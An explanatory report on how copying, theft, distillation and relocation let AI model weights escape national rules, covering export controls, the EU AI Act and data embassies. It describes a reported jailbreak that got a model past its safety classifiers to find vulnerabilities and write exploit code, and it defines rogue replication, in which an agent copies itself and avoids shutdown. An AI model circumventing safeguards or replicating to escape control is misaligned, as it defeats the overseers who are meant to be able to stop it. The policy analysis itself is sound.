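# AI models that cross borders: how copying and relocation strain national safety rules

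## What crosses the border when an AI model moves

A trained AI model is a set of computer files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run it in any country. AI laws, however, mostly apply to a territory, the companies based there or the market there, all of which are harder to move than files. A government may require developers to test their models, block dangerous uses and report accidents, but the same model could be running abroad a day later under none of those requirements. *Unlocking the Weights*, a briefing for corporate clients by the American law firm Cooley, says that lawmakers have begun to examine the movement of models and their weights across borders, and that the rules are still changing.

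### The parts of a working model

The core of a model is its weights, which are numbers that start out more or less random. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. During training, software shows the model huge amounts of text (and often images), compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts each number slightly to improve the next prediction. When training ends, the numbers stay fixed. An engineer who opens the file sees only numbers, with no line that reads as a rule or a fact.

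Running the finished model is called inference. A program loads the weights into memory, turns the user's words into numbers, and combines those numbers with the weights through repeated multiplication to get the next fragment of text (a token). It repeats this until the answer is complete. The program is ordinary software, much of it free, so the weights are the harder part to obtain. Training and inference need very different amounts of compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculation done on them.

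An agent is a model connected to software, called a harness, that lets it act. The harness passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats this until the task is finished. A chatbot only shows its answer to the person who asked, but an agent on a server in one country can log in to a machine in another.

Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell only the models' outputs. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. "Open-weight" is a looser term than "open-source". Cooley notes that many open-weight models come with custom licences that limit commercial use, redistribution or the training of rival models.

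### Copying, and what it costs

When a model is said to "leave" a country or "migrate", it has nearly always been copied. The original stays where it was, and a second working model now exists elsewhere with no technical connection to the first. Regulating the original therefore gives the first state no control over the copy. If the state orders the developer to repair, restrict or delete the original, the copy will go on running unchanged.

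Mistral AI's product page, *Mistral Large 4* (2026), for example, lists the Paris company's largest model at 1.05 trillion parameters, used here as another word for weights. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported on 6 October 2026 that the company had opened a preview of the model that day and planned to publish the weights on 27 October. They went up two days late, on 29 October, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

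Engineers can store each parameter at different levels of precision. At 8 bits, or one byte, 1.05 trillion parameters take up about 1.05 terabytes. A network link of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, so the transfer time is

1,050 GB ÷ 1.25 GB/s = 840 seconds, or 14 minutes.

That assumes the transfer runs at the link's full speed, which seldom happens in practice, but the link itself is ordinary. VRLA Tech's *Mistral Medium 3.5 Released*, a hardware seller's guide to running a much smaller Mistral model, recommends 10-gigabit networking as a minimum. The same file would take just under a day over a 100-megabit household line.

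The copy then needs hardware to run on. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB. The weights would fit, leaving only 78 GB, about 7%, for everything else, chiefly the intermediate results that accumulate as a conversation gets longer. This estimate rests on arithmetic rather than a published test, but it is plausible. news.at notes that every example in Mistral's documentation for the model uses eight chips, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* lists a single H200 server as enough for the 675-billion-parameter predecessor at the same precision.

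Mistral Large 4 needs all its parameters in memory, even though it uses only about 52 billion of them at any one step. The model consists largely of 128 sub-networks, called experts, and each step uses four of them plus one that is always active. The selection changes from token to token, so all the experts have to be available. Compression does reduce the memory needed. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives about 610 GB for the 4-bit version, which four of Nvidia's newer chips can run and which the same 10-gigabit link would transfer in about eight minutes. Third parties have compressed the model to 233 GB, though nobody has published a measurement of how much ability it loses.

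Mistral trained the model in its own French data centre on about 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, drawing some 10 megawatts, according to Journal du Net (Lautier gives the figure as 3,800). Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* puts the duration at two months, and three more weeks of training followed between the preview and the release. Leaving aside differences between chips, a single eight-chip server would need more than 80 years to match the chip-hours of those first two months. Even so, this was a small training run. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief science officer, told Journal du Net that the largest competitors use several hundred thousand to a million chips.

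Training at this scale therefore leaves traces that a government can find, such as a building, a power contract and a large order of chips, but copying the model leaves almost none.

Publication also reduced Mistral's control over the model. During the preview, the company monitored access and automatically blocked malicious requests, particularly those involving cyberattacks. That monitoring does not cover people who run downloaded copies. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president for science, presents publication as an advantage because access to a model is much harder to cut off once its weights are all over the internet. Customers who fear being cut off by a supplier or a foreign government will agree. But it also means that regulators cannot effectively recall the model. If France ordered Mistral to withdraw it, the company could remove its download page and close its service, but every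 existing copy would still run.

Some of the developer's precautions cross the border with the file. Mistral reports that, in its own tests, the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, and those refusals come from the weights. But anyone who holds the weights can train them further, and the licence allows it. The licence also still applies after the move, so anyone who wants to sell access to the model as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral. That is a private right, which the company must enforce itself.

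### Routes abroad

A model, or much of what it can do, can reach another country in six main ways.

- The developer publishes the weights, and copies go wherever someone wants to download them.
- The developer places a copy in a foreign data centre under licence, either its own or a partner's, and sells inference from there.
- An intruder or a disloyal employee steals the weights. The developer may be slow to notice, because nothing goes missing.
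- Someone abroad puts a great many questions to the model and trains another model on the answers. This is distillation, and it carries over some of the abilities without any of the weights.
- An agent sets up a working copy of a model on another machine without human help, which is self-replication. If it also obtains resources and avoids shutdown, outside anyone's control, the term is rogue replication.
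- The developer itself relocates, with its staff, its know-how and its files. Here the original may leave as well.

A regulator's options depend largely on whether an identifiable company decides to make the transfer. Publication, licensed hosting and relocation all require such a decision, which the home state can forbid or attach conditions to. Theft and rogue replication happen without the developer's consent, and distillation often breaches the developer's terms of use. Rules against these have to set security requirements for the developer or apply to whoever controls the machines at the destination.

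Remote access differs from all six. When a user in one country queries a server in another, text crosses the border while the weights stay on the server. Similarly, when an agent runs on a server at home and operates a computer abroad, only its actions cross. The operator can still watch the traffic, block a customer or switch the model off, and the state where the server is located can order it to do so. These controls don't work on a copy that someone else holds.

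Customers can find it hard to tell whether a model has been copied into a country or is being accessed from abroad. Mistral AI's *Regional inference, open models, new compute* describes a service that lets customers choose whether their requests run in Europe or in the United States. Those who choose the United States use a copy of the model there, even if they don't think about it. Official announcements can be even vaguer. In Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access*, a Saudi minister cited a partnership between the Saudi company Humain and the American company xAI, which makes the Grok model, "to deploy Grok in the Kingdom". This could mean putting the model's weights on Saudi servers or connecting to servers in America. Saudi authorities could seize the weights in the first case but could only block the connection in the second.

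### On what grounds a state claims authority

Territory is the oldest and strongest basis for jurisdiction. A state governs what is on its soil, including servers, offices and the people who work in them, and it has police and courts there to enforce its orders.

A state can also base jurisdiction on nationality. It can bind its own citizens and companies wherever they act, so France could in principle impose duties on Mistral for what the company does with its American servers.

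A state may also claim authority over conduct abroad because that conduct affects people or markets at home. Data protection laws commonly do this. Saudi Arabia's law covers businesses established in the kingdom and overseas businesses that process its residents' personal data, with fines of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), according to National Law Review's *Saudi Arabia Proposes Significant Data Protection Changes*. The European Union's AI Act also covers foreign companies that offer models on the EU market.

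A state can have grounds for a rule without being able to enforce it. It may legislate for a company on another continent, but its officials cannot enter a data centre there without the host state's permission. Agreement between states therefore matters as a separate ground, since one state can consent to another's law applying on its territory.

The clearest example is the data embassy. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* defines it as a data centre that stands in one country under the legal jurisdiction and control of another, and traces the first to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. ITPro's *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* dates it to 2015. Estonia runs most of its public services online, and its diplomats had been carrying hard drives of critical state data to embassies abroad as a precaution. Officials wanted a better arrangement and chose Luxembourg,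 partly because small countries tend to be flexible and partly because its data centres had the highest reliability rating available. Monaco has a data embassy there too. Daniel Nieto, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told ITPro that a true data embassy rests on a bilateral treaty that gives the server racks the same immunity as a physical embassy. An ordinary backup in a foreign data centre lacks that immunity, and the host country's courts can reach it with a warrant.

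Commentators disagree about how far the idea extends. The legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), uses the Estonian case to argue that a state can exercise digital sovereignty effectively outside its territory, against the usual assumption that sovereignty stops at the border. Nighat Nighat of the Aapti Institute is more sceptical. In Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*, she cites the drone strikes that hit Amazon's data centres in West Asia in March 2026 and warns that poorer countries may end up with a familiar dependency under the name of sovereignty. The two positions are partly compatible, since a treaty can settle whose judge may sign a warrant while the guest state still depends on the host for electricity, physical security and continued goodwill. Estonia built its centre for government registers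 and services, with a friendly host inside the EU, so using a data embassy to house a commercial AI model would extend the idea considerably.

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. The draft, summarised in DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025), has three categories of hub. A foreign government would run a Private Hub for itself. In an Extended Hub, authorised companies would operate under the foreign government's laws. In a Virtual Hub, a local provider would run the facility, but foreign law would govern what customers kept there. A hub could be a whole data centre or a physically isolated and clearly marked section of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), so different countries' laws might apply in different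 parts of the same building.

Accounts differ on how far Saudi law would still apply. According to Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*, operators would be subject only to the laws of their home countries. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) describes a range, from full autonomy for the guest to hybrid arrangements in which Saudi courts could assist foreign ones. Semafor's account fits the three categories better. Computer Weekly also reported a motive besides reassuring customers. Analysts thought the law could help the kingdom obtain AI chips that the United States restricted at the time.

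The draft is not in force. Semafor described it as not yet enacted in January 2026. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a law firm's guide that was online in May, gives the same status, and the draft appears not to have been enacted since. According to the guide, the draft contains no rules for AI as such, despite its title. It would determine which country's law applies inside the hub. If the guest country has no AI safety law, a model in the hub might not be covered by any.

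### One model, four countries

Suppose a developer trains a model in country A and licenses it to a company from country C. The company keeps its copy on servers in country B and sells access to customers in country D.

| Country | Link to the model | Ground of authority | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Home of the developer and site of the training | Territory and nationality | Safety tests before release, protection of the weights, a licence before they go abroad |
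| B | Site of the servers | Territory | Physical and network security, inspection, shutdown of the machines |
| C | Home of the company that sells access | Nationality | Records, checks on customers, accident reports, wherever the servers are |
| D | Home of the customers | Effects | Protection of personal data, warnings to users, a ban on sale |

Some duties overlap. If the service leaks the personal data of customers in D, then B, C and D may all require a report, each with its own form and deadline. Duties can also conflict. Saudi Arabia is consulting on a clause under which companies "shall store Personal Data within the Kingdom". If D had such a rule, the company from C would have to justify keeping its customers' data in B.

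Other duties lapse, and these are easier to overlook. A's testing rule applied to the model as the developer released it. If the company from C then trains its copy further, the altered model may never face a safety test. A no longer has jurisdiction over anyone responsible for the change, B regulates the building, C's law may cover developers but not resellers, and D's regulators see only the finished service. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues, without reference to borders, that so many parties help build and deploy a general-purpose model that it becomes hard to say who is responsible for what it does. When those parties are in four countries, each government can reasonably assume that another is dealing with the problem. A could close part of the gap by requiring its developer to write safety terms into the licence,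 though C's courts might not enforce them.

Small changes to the example greatly change which countries have authority. If a customer in D downloads published weights and runs them on a server there, B and C are no longer involved. D now has full territorial authority over that copy, but any duty it has placed on "providers" may apply to nobody except the user. If B hosts the copy in a data embassy under A's law, A regains authority over that copy only. If a thief or a rogue agent put the copy in B, no company from C is involved. A and D may have ample legal grounds to act, but only B can switch the machine off, and B may not know it is there.

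### Four views and four questions

Governments and their advisers are divided among four main views on what to do in a case like this. Some would use security rules and export controls to keep the weights from leaving A. Others would not restrict the weights but would regulate any company that sells to customers in D, wherever it is based. A third group would control the chips needed to run a copy in B, by national rule or by treaty. A fourth accepts that models will spread and would focus on coping with the consequences.

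Part of the disagreement is about values, but much of it is about four questions of fact. The first is how much capability can leave as a file. This matters most to those who would guard the weights, because there is less left to guard if the best freely available models are nearly as good as the guarded ones. The second is whether a model can spread by itself and whether anyone could stop it. The answer affects every rule that has to be addressed to a company, and self-spreading models would make control over chips more valuable. The third is whether a state can enforce its rules on a model or developer abroad. This will largely decide whether market regulation works against a company with no office or assets in the country. The fourth is whether strict rules make developers leave. This matters to any government thinking of acting alone, since a developer that moves to a more lenient country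 takes its next model with it.

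## The case for keeping model weights from leaving

Those who want to keep weights in the country that produced them argue that once a copy leaves, nobody can recall it and the developer's monitoring no longer covers it, as the release of Mistral Large 4 illustrates. A single leak is therefore enough for a state to lose control of a model, even if it guards every other copy perfectly. On this view, the only dependable time to act is before the first copy leaves.

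A government can also reverse a decision to hold a model back. If the model turns out to be harmless, the government can release it a month later, having lost a month's benefits. It cannot undo a decision to let a harmful model leave, so waiting is safer when nobody has fully measured what a model can do.

The fullest technical statement of the view is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues worked out what it would take to stop different attackers from stealing a model. Nevo has since proposed a national programme to reach the highest level of protection in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The US Commerce Department has acted on the view under presidents of different parties, putting a licence requirement on the most advanced weights in January 2025 and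 on two named models in June 2026.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, shares part of this view. It keeps its weights private and restricts its most dangerous model to selected partners. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it promises government testers early access to its most capable models and asks for "strong regulation" that applies equally to its competitors. But Anthropic was also the target of the June 2026 order and disputed the grounds for it.

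### Guarding the file

A licence requirement stops only people who apply for licences. Stopping thieves takes security, and RAND's report supplied the scale that specialists now use to describe it. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking and says that the authors estimated how feasible each would be for different classes of attacker. The report's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) correspond to those classes. A laboratory at each level should be able to withstand the following:

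- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who attack opportunistically and put moderate effort into any one target.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, and insiders who abuse their access.
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading state cyber agencies.
- SL5: the operations to which the very best of those agencies give top priority.

Even SL5 does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first set of detailed requirements published in 2026, defines it as protection that "could plausibly thwart" operations by institutions whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

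The gap between SL3 and SL5 matters a great deal for export policy because export licensing is chiefly meant to keep model weights from rival states. A laboratory at SL3 can keep out criminals but not a rival state that badly wants the weights. If laboratories are at SL3, the main adversary can steal the weights even when the law bars their export.

Outsiders have to guess how well the laboratories protect their model weights. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights that the research organisation FAR.AI has put online, the speaker offers a personal estimate because such things are "not publicly stated anywhere". Nevo's call for a national sprint implies that SL5 is still some way off. Companies have good reason not to advertise their weaknesses, but this secrecy leaves legislators unable to check the assumption behind the whole view.

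Some of the practical measures appear in conditions that BIS (2025), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, wrote for data centres holding American weights. (BIS administers US export licences.) The weights had to sit on devices that no other organisation used, in server rooms without windows, with guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm and a 15-minute response. The operator had to vet staff and look for insider threats. It also had to cap how fast data could leave through every interface to the weights. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the whole model within six months, the interface could offer only narrow, carefully reviewed functions such as inference. For a file the size of Mistral Large 4, the dividing line would be

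1.05 trillion bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 67 kilobytes per second.

This rate is nearly 19,000 times slower than a 10-gigabit link, which could carry the same file in 14 minutes. A popular chatbot sends out text faster than that in ordinary use, so a speed limit alone can't keep the weights from leaving.

Measures like these slow down researchers as well as thieves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* acknowledges this by calling for standards that account for productivity. A laboratory facing commercial competition has an incentive to stop well short of SL5 unless the government pays for the security or also requires it of all its competitors.

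### How export law treats a file

An export licence is government permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. For a file, sending includes uploading it to a foreign server or flying abroad with it on a laptop. The exporter tells BIS who will receive the item and how it will be used, and BIS decides under a policy that usually favours approval for some countries and denial for others.

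US law also treats some disclosures within the country as exports. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is an Indian citizen, the law counts this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The rule exists because people take what they have learned with them. It fits model weights awkwardly, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers and looking at them teaches an engineer almost nothing. But an engineer with access could run the model or copy the file, so in a laboratory the rule mainly affects which employees may open which systems.

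BIS applied this machinery to weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued a week before President Biden left office in January 2025. The rule added an entry numbered 4E091 to the list of controlled items. The entry covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, an operation being roughly one addition or multiplication. Mistral Large 4 gives a sense of scale. Each of its 4,000 or so training chips can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so two months at full speed would come to

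4,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is half the threshold, and no real training run keeps its chips at full speed. So a trillion-parameter model would probably have fallen outside the control even if Mistral had kept it private.

The threshold could also rise. BIS did not control a model if training it took fewer operations than would be needed to match the most advanced published model on an average of widely used benchmarks. The effective threshold was therefore that number or 10²⁶, whichever was larger. If someone had published a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, a private model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have stopped being controlled the same day. *The Parting Blow*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the scale as floating upwards with open-weight models and expresses sympathy for the companies that had to work out where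 they stood on it, either by self-classifying or by asking BIS. The logic of a rising threshold is sound, since a licence requirement achieves little once an equally good model is free to download. Published weights were exempt, and BIS added that its data-centre conditions should not be read as preventing "intentional publication".

Above the threshold, sending weights to any country required a licence. BIS would presume denial for any recipient that had its headquarters, or its parent company's headquarters, outside the United States and 18 listed partners. Companies from the listed countries could use a standing exception to keep weights in secure facilities in most of the world, though not in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. BIS also exempted those companies' permanent employees from the deemed-export rule, so a laboratory in San Francisco could have let permanent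 Indian or Chinese staff work on its weights without a licence for each.

The control also covered weights trained abroad if the data centre used chips under US export control, which would include most large clusters outside China. But BIS stated in the data-centre conditions that it did not prohibit selling remote access to a model through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's server.

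The control was never enforced. Two days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, told its staff not to enforce it and called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that had to go to Congress for review. The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, 22 months after the control became law, as part of a new regulation mostly about chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists 4E091, and its extension to weights made abroad, among the provisions that BIS removed.

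### The Fable 5 order

While that control went unused, Commerce applied export law to two models by name. An executive order of 2 June 2026 had encouraged developers to let the government examine advanced models before release. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic gave officials a preview and worked with them to reduce the risks. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so it gave access only to a small group of partners for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, chiefly smaller AI systems called classifiers that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

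Three days later, on Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). With immediate effect, the letter required a licence for any foreign national to use either model, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic employees who were not US citizens, whom the 2025 rule had deliberately exempted. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. HSF Kramer calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, and notes that earlier controls mostly covered chips and computing hardware.

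Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The researchers used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials presumably worried that only Fable 5's safeguards kept Mythos 5 from the general public. National Law Review reports that Anthropic complained it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

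Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak exposed nothing weaker models couldn't find. In its tests, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. But Anthropic was testing its own product in a dispute with its regulator, and the tests cover only what the Amazon researchers did. They can't rule out that a better jailbreak would unlock more, and Anthropic itself says that making a model immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, the department's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that had prompted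 its order.

The dispute ended in an agreement. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless programming work. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. In exchange, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the company promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to contribute to standards for later models. The government thus obtained commitments through an 18-day order from a company that had already been cooperating. This looks like success to those who think governments need leverage over developers. Anthropic drew a different lesson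 and called for a "durable, transparent process".

The difficulty arose partly because nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should step in. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score very low on what it adds to existing tools, if Anthropic's tests are right.

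### Whether access counts as an export

The weights of Fable 5 stayed on their servers throughout. Tech Policy Press observes that traditional export controls assume an item moves from one jurisdiction to another, but with a hosted American model, only access to a capability crosses the border. The order's validity therefore depends on whether letting a foreigner use a model is legally an export.

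Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case that export controls apply to frontier models. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and they exist to govern capabilities with both civilian and military uses, such as these models. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. He has also raised a narrower theory, under which the controlled item would be the model's answer rather than the model. US law controls information necessary to develop certain items, so giving a foreign user an answer that contains such information might be an export.

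An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog rejects this theory as a defence of the June order. The letter named the two models but did not identify particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs might help someone develop. The outputs also didn't exist yet, and BIS has previously said that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

The department's own record helps the critics. Its 2025 rule did not restrict API access, and it had long advised that renting out computing power is not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and adds that BIS had lobbied for a new statute on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to regulate it. In November 2026 BIS claimed that power for rented chips. This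 moves it towards the broader reading, but the November rule concerns computing capacity, and neither it nor the agreement with Anthropic settles the position of hosted models. The critics seem to me to have the better argument on the text, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to comply.

The legal question matters to the wider view because the argument about recall doesn't apply to hosted access. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off everywhere within hours. A developer can't recall what users have already obtained, such as exploit code or answers saved for distillation. This may justify restricting some users or outputs, but it is a much weaker reason to exclude every foreigner than the fear of losing the weights would be.

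### What the controls miss, and whom they burden

The most obvious gap is that the 2025 rule exempted published weights, so a developer needed no licence to release a model to the whole world but did need one to place a private copy with a single customer in Brazil. Developers that keep their weights private already have strong commercial reasons to guard them. The licence therefore adds protection in a fairly narrow set of cases, mainly licensed hosting abroad and the relocation of a developer. Supporters of the control can fairly answer that hosting abroad is growing and that a licence lets the government require guards, vetting and rate limits at the foreign site. But the licence is then a way of extending security measures, and those measures provide most of the protection.

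Models built abroad are even harder to regulate. The 2025 rule claimed authority over them through their use of American chips, so it could not cover developers that used other chips. Mistral Large 4 was trained in France on American chips, but the rule would not have covered it because its developer published it, and probably also because it was below the threshold.

Know-how can leave more easily than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier report's method to the techniques that make models better, and identifies 44 ways to attack them. These techniques are found in code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. A rival with the techniques and enough chips can train its own model without obtaining the weights. Deemed-export rules could in theory cover such conversations, but a laboratory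 that applied them strictly would struggle to employ foreign researchers.

The restrictions fall heavily on allies. The June order treated a French hospital the same as a hostile intelligence service. The government first eased the restrictions for American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international Glasswing partners, whose purpose was to defend software against attack. National Law Review advised companies to trace every internal tool and automated agent that might pass a request to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, since a foreign employee or contractor could be using the model indirectly. Foreign customers who lost Fable 5 overnight also have a new reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off. These effects are hard to reconcile with the American government's own strategy. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review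 and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) quotes the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls for exporting "hardware, models, software, applications, and standards" to allied countries.

Supporters can reply that this was the fault of one hasty order. The 2025 rule was more careful, since it exempted employees and listed partner countries. But the list included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, so a German company could have used the standing exception while a Polish one would have faced a presumption of denial.

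Their more important reply is that imperfect control is still worthwhile, because delaying attackers has value. Project Glasswing applies this principle by giving defenders the strongest tool first, so that they can repair what they can before attackers have anything similar. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders fix a tenth of the remaining vulnerabilities each month and that a comparable model becomes freely available after six months. About 53% (0.9⁶) of the vulnerabilities would then remain. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights after one month would find 90% still open, but criminals without the file would have to wait the full six months.

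The reply holds if preparation reduces the harm, as it does with software flaws, and if someone uses the time to prepare. The guarded model must also be meaningfully more capable than what foreigners can get elsewhere. There may have been no such gap for the behaviour that prompted the June order, since Kimi K2.7 could already do the same thing in Anthropic's tests.

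## The case for regulating whoever serves the market

Only a few countries have developers whose weights are worth guarding. The others face models from abroad, but they control access to their own customers. Supporters of regulating that access argue that where a company trained or stores a model matters little. If it wants to sell in Germany, it has to meet the rules that apply in Germany, as a foreign carmaker does. Moving to a more lenient country doesn't exempt it from those rules, and anyone who sells access to a leaked copy in Germany has to meet them too.

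The European Union's legislators wrote this view into the AI Act. In *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer make a related argument for "deployer states", which have no large developers but do have businesses that adapt other companies' models for particular uses. Because this work is much like ordinary software development, the paper predicts that many small firms will do it rather than a few giants. The state can penalise these firms without any foreign government's help because they are within its borders. Each firm also has an interest in stopping competitors from gaining an advantage by ignoring the law. And a regulator that faces many small firms is less likely to lose its best staff to them than one that faces OpenAI or Google.

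The scholars' argument depends on the market for applications staying competitive, which was a forecast when they made it. They also concede that foreign developers are much harder to regulate. They think only a handful of states, which they call "regulatory oligarchs", can enforce digital rules abroad. They say the rest should form coalitions to influence international technical standards, where each national body usually has one vote. On this view, most states have considerable power over local businesses but little over model developers, whereas the EU, with its larger market, claims power over both.

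### Whom the AI Act covers

The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks, and a system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a tool for marking exams. The provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system professionally.

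*Article 2*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the Act to any provider that places a system or general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based, and to deployers located in the Union. It also covers providers and deployers abroad if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which summarises its guidelines on the subject, this can happen through an API, a download, a cloud service or an application that contains the model. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

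The rule about output reaches furthest. In *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, Bartylla distinguishes two situations. In the first, which legislators had in mind, a European business sends data to a foreign contractor, who processes it with AI and returns the results. In the second, which is more difficult, a foreign company uses AI at its own headquarters, for example to assess applicants for a job in Europe. Bartylla would settle most such cases by asking whether other EU law, such as data protection or anti-discrimination law, already covers the activity. He would also excuse providers that have done everything reasonable to keep their systems' output out of the Union, since the user triggers the rule but the provider bears most of the consequences.

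The output rule covers only AI systems, so a foreign developer of a general-purpose model has no duties as a model provider until somebody puts the model itself on the Union market. The Act also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as research, testing and development before release. A developer abroad could have an unreleased model stolen without having broken any of the Act's rules on models in the market.

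### Duties and powers

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, have additional obligations. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the repealed American rule. Training Mistral Large 4 took at most about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the model would exceed the EU threshold if its chips averaged more than about a fifth of full speed. A provider can argue that its model isn't dangerous despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can add a model that falls below it.

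These providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft. The EU therefore requires foreign developers to guard their weights if they want to sell in Europe, which is much of what supporters of weight security want.

A provider outside the Union must first appoint an authorised representative inside it. Under Article 54 (as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu), the representative checks that the documentation exists and that the provider has met its obligations, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office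 why. The authorities therefore get an address, a set of documents and possibly an early warning, but they can't fine the representative in the provider's place, because the article on fines for general-purpose models covers only providers.

The strongest power is in *Article 93* of the Commission's edition of the Act. The Commission "may request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Although the article calls this a request, ignoring it is an offence. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, when a provider intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The 3% limit is the higher of the two once turnover passes €500 million. A small laboratory could in theory be fined more than its annual income, although the Act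 requires fines to be proportionate and the Court of Justice can reduce them.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require measures against risks, impose fines and request a model's withdrawal. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In a statement about the change, the Commission called technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and said it might use the new powers where discussions were not enough.

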